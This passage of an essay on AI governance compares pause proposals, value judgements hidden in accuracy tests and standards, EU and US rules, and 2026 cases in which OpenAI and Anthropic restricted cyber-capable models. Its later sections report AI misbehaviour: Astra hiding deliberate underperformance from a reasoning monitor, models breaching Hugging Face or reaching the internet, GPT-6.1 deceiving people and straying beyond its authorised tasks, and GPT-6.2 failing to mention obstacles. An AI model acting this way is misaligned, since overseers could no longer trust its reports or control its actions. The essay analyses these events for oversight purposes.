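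The Sanders and Casar bill would make such an agreement a goal of American policy, but would halt work at home even without one. A country that stops first shows that it is serious, but gives up much of what it could have offered other countries to get them to stop. It could keep that bargaining power by waiting, but this would give every other country an excuse to wait too.

### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

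On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the leading AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

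That last remark sounds like support for a prohibition. Like a prohibition, the proposal would stop development by default at each limit, and a company that wanted to continue would have to justify doing so. If every leading company took part, none could cite a less careful rival as a reason to continue, as the escape clauses in earlier company policies allowed.

Structurally, though, the proposal is a threshold scheme. Its limit moves once a company has adequate safeguards, which makes it a conditional permission, much like OpenAI's earlier promise to halt at its "Critical" level. The main novelty is that the limits would apply to general ability, and to several companies at once. With a general limit, nobody needs to foresee the particular catastrophe, but it is harder to tell which safeguards would be adequate, because a model that is further ahead of people overall might be dangerous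 in biology, in cyberattack or in neither.

The proposal would amount to prohibition only if companies could fail to justify the next step and then had to stay where they were, indefinitely if necessary. That depends on who judges the safeguards. A group of companies that all wanted to continue would have the same motive to be lenient as a single company, and each would soon need approval for its own model. Even a strict and independent judge could establish only that the safeguards were adequate, and the Statement also calls for public agreement.

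## Whether tests and standards already contain the value decision

All four positions rely on separating the value judgement from the test. Defenders of testing say that whoever writes the requirement or threshold makes the value judgement beforehand, and that the tester only measures. Critics say that testers and standards committees make many value judgements as they work, without any mandate. If the critics are right, a parliament that decides first and tests afterwards has left part of its decision to the people running the test.

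### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the critics their main argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. The 5% standard that Winner criticised deals with this risk by setting the same threshold however serious a mistake would be.

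The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept any hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and let others decide what to do about it. Defenders of AI testing have much the same division of labour in mind. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already judged the evidence good enough to accept that the figure is right.

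### Two cut-offs for the same system

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI system to screen 10,000 people for melanoma, a skin cancer that 100 of them have. The system estimates each person's probability of having it, and the hospital sends everyone above a cut-off to a dermatologist. A false alarm puts a healthy person through an unnecessary examination and some anxiety, while a miss leaves a cancer untreated. Where the hospital should set the cut-off depends on how much weight it gives each error.

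The last two columns add up the harm, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as either 4 or 19:

| Cut-off | Cancers found | Misses | False alarms | Harm if a miss counts as 4 | Harm if a miss counts as 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 10 | 310 | 350 | 500 |
| 20% | 70 | 30 | 130 | 250 | 700 |

For the same system and the same patients, the higher cut-off is better if a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and the lower one is better if a miss is 19 times as bad.

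The best cut-off follows from a short calculation. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). Flagging a person causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not flagging them causes p × C_FN. Flagging does less harm when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

With costs of 1 and 19, the right-hand side is 1/20, or 5%. With costs of 1 and 4, it is 1/5, or 20%. The probability comes from the data, but even ten million more patient records would not supply the costs. A hospital short of dermatologists might choose 4, and a patient with an odd-looking mole might choose 19.

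Jeffrey's reply works fairly well here, because an engineer could give the health ministry both rows of the table and let it choose. Inductive risk therefore proves that somebody has to set the cut-off, but not that the tester does. A tester who reports a plain "pass" at one cut-off has either set it or accepted someone else's choice.

### Choices inside an accuracy test

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes into testing for this, and its main example is also melanoma detection. The paper identifies four choices that combine technical work with value judgement: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the pass mark.

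The choice of metric alone can decide the result. Plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, gives misses and false alarms equal weight. In the invented example it is 96.8% at the lower cut-off and 98.4% at the higher one, but a system that flagged nobody would score 99%. Similarly, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a system that never detects melanoma could score about as well in the general population as an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%.

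Developers often combine several metrics into one score. Recall (R) is the share of cancers the system finds, and precision (P) is the share of flagged people who have cancer. The F-score combines them as (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where a higher β gives more weight to recall. In the example, the higher cut-off scores higher when β is 2 (0.58 to 0.56), and the lower one scores higher when β is 3 (0.69 to 0.64). Few patients would know this setting exists, and an auditor who saw only the final score could not easily work out what value judgment it contained.

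Measurement involves choices too. A developer wants the test data to resemble the people who will use the system, with the right mix of sexes, ages, ethnic groups and diagnoses. Getting every combination right is hard unless the dataset is very large, so developers often balance each characteristic separately. The overall shares then look correct, but the data may include too few Black women, for example, to show whether the system fails them.

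The tester might set the pass mark by comparing the system with a dermatologist, but has to choose between an average one and the best. If the system replaces yearly check-ups by specialists, it should presumably do better than the specialists. A lower standard may be enough if the system only helps family doctors notice moles they would otherwise ignore.

Some of these choices are uncontested. Nobody wants a screening system that flags nobody, so rejecting plain accuracy as the measure for a rare disease is close to a purely technical correction. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also analyse how assessors could reach different verdicts, not how often real assessors do. Still, their account of measurement is a problem for Jeffrey's reply. A ministry can choose between two cut-offs, but it cannot review every decision about which photographs go into a test set, and the probabilities it receives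 depend on those decisions.

Providers must at least list their metrics and justify them in the technical documentation, so an outsider with access can find some of the judgements. The Act doesn't specify which metric suits which use or what a justification should contain.

### How much evaluation is enough

Capability evaluators also have to decide when to stop testing. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) discusses how much testing a regulator may demand of a developer. Several of the researchers work at the Commission's AI Office. The paper compares three ways to check whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the code that contains the flaw. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but takes more effort to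 set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most.

A regulator could require the cheap test first and the others only if the model does well. It would still have to decide when it is confident enough to stop testing, which depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to burden the developer of a harmless one. Mougan and colleagues say that the final balance requires "a scientifically grounded normative judgment". They wrote in a personal capacity, but they are not hostile to testing, so the critics can fairly cite them.

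Developers also weigh false alarms against misses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI accepts more false alarms this way to get fewer misses. Most people would probably approve, but this was the company's choice and did not follow from the evaluation itself.

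### Who judges that a risk is acceptable

Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires that residual risk be "judged to be acceptable" but, in the European Commission's consolidated text, does not specify who makes that judgment. The natural reading is that the provider does, because the same paragraph deals with the measures a provider takes to reduce risk.

CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires the provider to evaluate whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The provider must set objective criteria for this, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Management is responsible for the policy behind the criteria. The draft covers health, safety and fundamental rights, and an annex addresses how to set criteria for interference with those rights. A company that sells applicant-ranking software would therefore write down how much risk of unfair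 rejection it considers acceptable, within whatever limits discrimination law sets, and then check its own product against that.

The company has to set its criteria before it evaluates the risk, so the values do come before the test. But those values come from the company whose product is being tested, and in the Pfizer case a European court said that deciding what level of risk is unacceptable is a political responsibility.

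Legal scholars have tried to make the phrase more definite. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original version unworkable, partly because it applied to "any" residual risk. It recommended that legislators add considerations of reasonableness and of costs and benefits, and provide for more involvement of affected groups and guidance from regulators. The final text covers only "relevant" residual risk, but does not say that the judgement must be reasonable. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the duty using the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A court might adopt that reading, but somebody would still have to decide what is reasonable.

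### Acceptance criteria in the Code of Practice

For the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the EU relies on a voluntary code that developers can sign to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains a stopping rule. Signatories may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and where necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model.

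The developer also writes the criteria for that decision. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then explains and justifies how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for testing errors and safeguards that fail. Risk estimates can be as loose as "moderate". Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report that justifies releasing the model and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

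This is stricter than the companies' own promises, because an official reads the reasons. But the Code sets no level of risk that the official could check them against. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared developers' policies with the Code and found that Anthropic and OpenAI had not explained how they defined their thresholds. Anthropic had written that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". xAI did publish figures, including one that said a model should be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in a standard test. Anyone can check whether a model meets that limit, but it is hard to see why half is the right limit.

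### The mandate of the standards bodies

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the committee's first standard for the EU AI Act, which covers quality management. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider organises its work, not how much risk its product may carry. The risk-management standard is still a draft, and the German standards body DIN took comments on it until 11 November. The standard on accuracy was still being written in January.

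*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, by Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), sets out the case against leaving value judgements to a standards committee. Large companies can afford to send experts, while civil society groups often have only observer status. Companies may ignore a harmonised standard, but few do, because they would then have to prove compliance another way. Berendt and colleagues quote an earlier paper's prediction that standardisation is "arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur".

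They also say that neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto these standards, which is only partly right. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that Parliament or a member state can formally object once a standard has legal effect. But the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard.

The Commission sends officials to the committee, but they have no vote. It checks whether a finished standard satisfies the law, but says it has no other power to interfere with the technical content. When Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked which organisations the committee's experts worked for, the Commission replied that it had no documents showing this. This makes it hard for outsiders to check the group's allegation that a few large companies dominate the committee.

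The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. That clears the Commission's conduct, but it does not establish that a private committee should make value judgements. Openness has improved in one respect, as the EU's top court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards, which the Commission had refused to release (Euronews, 2024).

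Delays have weakened participation. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that an AI standard could skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. If the vote is skipped, the committee deals with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Companies could therefore be using a standard before anyone had answered a trade union's objection to how the draft treated acceptable risk.

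### Why experts have to fill in the detail

Defenders of standards reply that no parliament could do this work. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that without standards every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would struggle to compare them. A duty to manage risk becomes workable only when someone breaks it down into tasks, records and checks.

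They also accept much of what the critics say. A general standard for AI cannot set error limits for every industry, because an error rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be too high in medical diagnosis. They suggest that general standards define the methods and separate standards for each industry set the limits. A committee on diagnostic software could then state how many cancers a system may miss, and health authorities and patients would have a specific figure to argue about.

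This would be an improvement if such standards appear and a public authority approves the numbers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even specialised standards will settle the value questions, because European standards bodies usually avoid them. If they are right, the complaint that standards committees usurp political decisions is somewhat misdirected. The committee has so far declined to decide what risk is acceptable, leaving the choice to individual companies, which have even less of a mandate.

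Legislators can still take the decision back, because they wrote the word "acceptable" and could replace it with a limit. That power answers the objection that nobody with a mandate is in control, but only if legislators can see what others have decided for them, and they rarely hear about a choice of β or of test photographs.

### What American states chose

American legislators tried leaving the final decision to courts. SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. One such harm was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, contained a similar ban. It defined critical harm as the death or serious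 injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage.

California and New York then chose to require disclosure. SB 53, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but does not forbid them to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed its ban on such releases and brought it close to SB 53.

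| Text | Does it bar release if the risk is too high? | Who judges first | Who can overrule that judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Yes | The provider | National authorities and courts |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | The developer | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| SB 1047, and the RAISE Act as first passed | Yes | The developer | A court, if the state sued |
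| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | No | The developer | Nobody, on whether the risk is acceptable |

American courts have long experience with "unreasonable", though the word is no more precise than "acceptable". In negligence cases, judges often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it might have prevented, multiplied by the chance of that harm. The calculation resembles the cut-off formula, except that a judge or jury supplies the costs. People without a stake in the product would thus have made the value judgement in public and given reasons. But a developer would have learned the answer only after releasing the model.

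Under SB 53, a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published rules, but not for writing lenient ones. OpenAI's framework document, which covers both California and the EU, defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but whether a model has reached a threshold is decided by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

### Verifiers who do not choose the risks

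Several states are turning to independent verification organisations, licensed expert bodies that check AI systems for someone other than the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe the new laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. California decided in September 2026 to license such bodies but does not require developers to use them. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. In Connecticut's pilot scheme, verifiers assess systems against risk standards that the state sets.

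Kalkar and colleagues want to keep the value decision away from the verifiers. Lawmakers would define which risks and uses need checking. The same model might need verification when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when someone uses it to draft emails. Standards bodies would write the criteria, and verifiers would apply them. A verifier's findings would be "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide what to do about them. Developers would pay into a common fund but could not choose who examined them.

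The scheme follows Jeffrey's division of labour, so Rudner's objection applies to it. A verifier who reports that a system meets a requirement has decided that the evidence is good enough. Kalkar and colleagues reduce this problem by having verifiers submit a plan before the evaluation and justify any departure from it, so others can question their choices before the results are in. Verifiers could also report results at several cut-offs, as in the melanoma table, and let an official choose the cut-off.

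The public may be less worried about experts than the critics are. In a survey by Fathom, a group that promotes these verifiers, 56% of Americans said they would entrust independent experts with developing guardrails for AI. This is some evidence that the public consents to delegation, but hardly evidence that it would let a company set the acceptable risk of its own product.

### What would settle the dispute

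To find out how much the choices inside a test matter, researchers could give several assessors the same system, data and legal text, and have each choose metrics, test sets and pass marks independently. If nearly all of them reached the same verdict, the defenders would be right in practice, whatever Rudner showed in principle.

If the verdicts differed, the researchers could repeat the exercise after specifying how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the verdicts then agreed, a legislature could take back most of the value decision by setting that one number. Continued disagreement would support the critics, because it would mean that the values are spread through many small choices that no legislature could specify in advance.

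The dispute about mandates depends on what institutions do after the high-risk duties take effect in December 2027. The defenders' claim that politicians remain in charge would be much stronger if Parliament or a member state objected to a standard because of the risk it allowed, and the Commission withdrew it. The claim would be weaker if companies selling similar products set very different levels of acceptable risk and no authority asked them why.

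## What happened when AI models crossed the thresholds

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each built AI models so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that they restricted who could use them. Both companies also added safeguards when their models crossed a threshold for dangerous ability, but neither gave up the capability itself.

### How OpenAI defined the "Critical" level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models from Low to Critical in four fields, including cybersecurity. A model would be rated Critical in cybersecurity if it could find previously unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" and write working attacks on them (zero-day exploits) without human help. It would also be rated Critical if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

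OpenAI planned to grade each model twice on the same tests, first without safeguards and adapted to bring out its most dangerous abilities, then with safeguards. It would release a model only if the safeguarded version scored Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that version scored High or lower.

Under OpenAI's 2023 policy, a model could score Critical without safeguards and still be released if safeguards brought its score down to Medium. OpenAI suggested that limiting a model to trusted users might be an effective safeguard. The policy never ruled out releasing a model with Critical abilities, so OpenAI did not simply reverse the policy when it later released one.

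The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), changed both the threshold and the response:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws | "Across all software projects" | In "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Other way to reach Critical | New attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal | The same |
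| Condition for further development | The safeguarded model scores High or lower | OpenAI halts until it has specified safeguards of a Critical standard, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for release | The safeguarded model scores Medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

When OpenAI assessed its model Astra in September 2026, it repeated the 2025 definition almost word for word. The company had reworded the threshold well over a year before Astra reached it, so it is unlikely to have done so to suit that model.

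The new wording also made the threshold easier to reach. Taken literally, the 2023 definition required a model to defeat all software, which perhaps no model ever will. Under the 2025 definition, a model only has to defeat many well-protected systems, so OpenAI has to add safeguards sooner. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator thezvi had objected to the first version partly because its Critical thresholds "seem too high".

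In 2023 OpenAI promised to repeat its tests on the safeguarded model and compare the score with a fixed level before going ahead. In 2025 it dropped the Low and Medium grades and left its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, to assess whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI could reasonably defend this change, because a safeguarded model's danger depends partly on who has access to it and how quickly the company bans abusive accounts, and a test of ability doesn't measure either. But the change also removed a fixed score that outsiders could have held the company to.

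OpenAI also stated in the 2025 change log that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". This implies that the company did not plan to abandon a capability if it was rated Critical.

### Four weeks from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on recent tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, a decision that a White House official described as voluntary in Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

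One of the example scenarios in OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, describes a more orderly sequence. Staff forecast that a model will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training the model until safeguards are in place, and outside auditors confirm that they work before the model gains the ability. With Astra, OpenAI already had a model that might have the ability when it gave its public warning, and some of the work on that model did not meet the new controls.

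On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and OpenAI's largest planned run of it was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development in response to safety concerns.

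It is unclear how far the threshold caused the pause. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the possible Critical rating and because other OpenAI models had breached Hugging Face. Fortune noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing at this threshold. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach. If the breach was the main cause, the pause is better evidence that companies respond to accidents than that they respond to thresholds.

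It is also debatable whether OpenAI fully kept its 2025 promise to "halt further development". On a strict reading, all work on Astra should have stopped on 7 August until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that it allowed only work that met the stricter controls. In 2025 it had also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

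OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By then, the public had known for 27 days that a Critical model might be coming, and for two days that the rating was confirmed.

### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and supervised attempts to break into real software, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which requires a model to build working attacks from known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. But OpenAI warned that Astra's training data might have included some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead.

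The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the process, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The attempts on real software are stronger evidence, because they come closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, and were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts later found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also found new flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account, within 12 hours.

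Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether Astra crossed the threshold depends on how many systems count as "many" and how much protection counts as "hardened". OpenAI could have cited Irregular's findings to justify rating the model High and avoided the extra duties during development. It chose the more demanding rating, which suggests that developers do not always interpret ambiguous results in their own favour.

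### Safeguards, access and approval

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra starting attacks without being asked. To guard against criminals, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added software that checks conversations and blocks dangerous answers, and applied stricter limits to suspicious accounts. In one test of prompts written to get round a model's refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the cyber requests. Astra refused 91.5%, leaving the other safeguards to catch the rest.

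OpenAI addressed the second danger by encrypting saved copies of the model, isolating its research computers and setting up automated monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions. It estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. In a simulated test based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

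One of these safeguards had become less reliable. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases in one set of questions, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". In a different experiment, a monitor that could also see Astra's actions detected every successful attack on a decoy target. OpenAI disclosed the weakness and released the model anyway, because it relied on several safeguards together and had found Astra more obedient than its predecessor.

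Far fewer people had access to the model's most advanced cyber functions than to the model itself. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power at first. OpenAI planned to extend some of that power later to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, users with ordinary access completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a trial attack to prove that a flaw was real, compared with 92% for users with Daybreak Blue access.

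So one customer can find the model almost useless for writing attacks while another finds the same model expert at it. The model still has the ability, and the safeguards control who can use it. Letting only defenders use it is worthwhile, because they often need to show that an attacker could exploit a flaw before they can repair it. But the arrangement depends on OpenAI vetting people correctly, on nobody stealing the accounts of those it approves, and on the model's refusals holding up against everyone else.

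On the 2023 scale, the version of Astra for ordinary users might well have scored Medium, since known tricks for evading its refusals produced no working attacks on ExploitBench. The version for vetted defenders would probably have scored higher, but the 2023 policy allowed that limiting access to trusted users could be a safeguard. OpenAI had dropped the scale and published no such score, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra would have met the original conditions.

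OpenAI approved the release itself. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. A board committee oversees such decisions. Four private teams from outside the company tried to defeat the safeguards and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. Under OpenAI's framework, none of these outside organisations could stop the release.

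### The model that OpenAI shelved

Later that month OpenAI did hold back a model. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

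The decision shows that a failed test can stop a commercial release, even one planned for the following month. But GPT-6.1 failed because of its behaviour, not because it had become too capable. Its predecessor had a Critical rating and was on sale. OpenAI had already accepted that a model could have such abilities, and was asking whether this one could be trusted with them.

In November, about a month later than planned, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated,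 which makes its good results somewhat harder to interpret.

In between, OpenAI had stopped work a second time, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. This pause was a response to an accident and involved no capability threshold. OpenAI's best-documented reasons for stopping work in 2026 were thus things its models had done, although the Critical rating does seem to have determined how much protection Astra received.

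### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to make them safe. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that pledge.

Anthropic's main reason was that its rivals would not stop. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. This argument and Karnofsky's objection to rigid promises are both serious, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. If their progress was a good reason not to pause, the original pledge should have made an exception for it, as Karnofsky's "escape clause" would have.

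The timing also weakens Anthropic's case. A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are weak. By the time models are dangerous enough for the promise to matter, the company knows what it would give up by pausing. Anthropic could reply that it revised the policy openly, and that saying honestly what it would do was better than making a promise it expected to break.

The newest version dates from July 2026. The company now relies heavily on published reports arguing that the risk from its models is low. METR reviewed part of one such report in October and tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited.

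In August, after OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If METR is right about why the risk was low, that statement will be less reassuring as Anthropic's models improve.

### The model that Anthropic withheld

In April 2026, about two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic decided against a general release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and organisations so they could find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers had similar tools.

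Anthropic withheld the model at its own discretion, and the model's system card explained that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. A defender of flexible policies can take this as evidence that a responsible company doesn't need a binding rule to act with restraint. But without one, nobody could have objected that Anthropic was breaking a rule if it had sold the model to everyone or changed its mind a week later.

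Withholding the model gave defenders a head start, though perhaps a short one. Five months later, OpenAI made Astra generally available with its strongest cyber functions restricted. Anthropic kept developing the Mythos line and announced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Withholding the earlier model had delayed wide access to these abilities, but it did not stop Anthropic or other developers from building more capable models.

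### Holding back a model and giving up a capability

A developer that holds back a model still has it. It can use the model internally, lend it to partners and learn from it how to build the next one. To give up the capability, the developer would have to delete the model or remove the ability from it, and then avoid training another model that had it. Neither company did this in any of the 2026 cases:

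| Case | What prompted it | What the developer held back | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Skill at exploiting software flaws | General release | The model, partners' access and work on successors |
| OpenAI's first pause, disclosed in August | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical rating | Some training, for two weeks or longer | Astra and the work that met stricter controls |
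| GPT-6 Astra, September | Critical rating in cybersecurity | Advanced cyber functions for most users | The model, on general release |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | A research model's access to the internet | Training and evaluation of the strongest models, for 11 days | The models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Failed alignment tests | Release | GPT-6 Astra on sale, and work on GPT-6.2 |

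The companies restricted the models' release and use but accepted their existence and possession. OpenAI also planned to let its own staff use Astra models to write code, after an initial period of tighter limits. It therefore faced some of the danger before any customer did. The Hugging Face breach, which occurred during testing of other models, had already shown that this could happen.

Giving up the ability might also have been impractical. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as understanding and repairing it, and OpenAI's customers pay for that skill. A company that refused to train any model able to find serious flaws would probably have had to stop improving its programming models. That may well be too great a sacrifice, but nobody outside the companies was asked to judge whether it was, and the thresholds did not require anyone inside the companies to do so.

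### Time and protection, or a condition for going ahead

People who favour thresholds can say that the system worked as designed. It gave OpenAI a reason to look for a specific danger, a name for it and a list of duties once the evidence appeared. Customers received a model that refused far more attacks than its predecessor, and maintainers received reports of serious flaws before the public had access to the model that found them. OpenAI also accepted delays and used much computing power for monitoring. All of this fits the reasoning behind if-then commitments.

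Critics can accept all these facts and still conclude that the thresholds had become conditions for going ahead. Axios wrote in August that although both companies were releasing models more slowly and selectively, "neither is stopping". "Critical" was the highest level in OpenAI's framework, yet the model was on sale 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also wrote the standard, ran most of the tests and judged the safeguards. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the promise had stopped any model that the public knows of.

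The critics are right that the thresholds worked as conditions for continuing, but developers had written them that way from the start. In 2023, OpenAI already intended to continue developing a Critical model once safeguards had lowered its score. The fairer complaint is that "Critical" sounds like a limit, and the public may have believed developers had promised to stop there.

Supporters have the better case on protection, though the evidence comes largely from OpenAI and nobody can observe what it would have done without a framework. OpenAI would probably have adopted some of the new security measures anyway, because they began as a response to the Hugging Face breach. The requirement to protect a Critical model during development, as well as when customers use it, owes more to the framework, because OpenAI wrote that requirement before it had any such model.

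The 2026 cases support the critics on whether a capability should exist. No threshold led a developer to decide against a capability, and none was written to do so. A board or legislature that wanted to rule on that question would have to make the decision separately.

### What later cases could show

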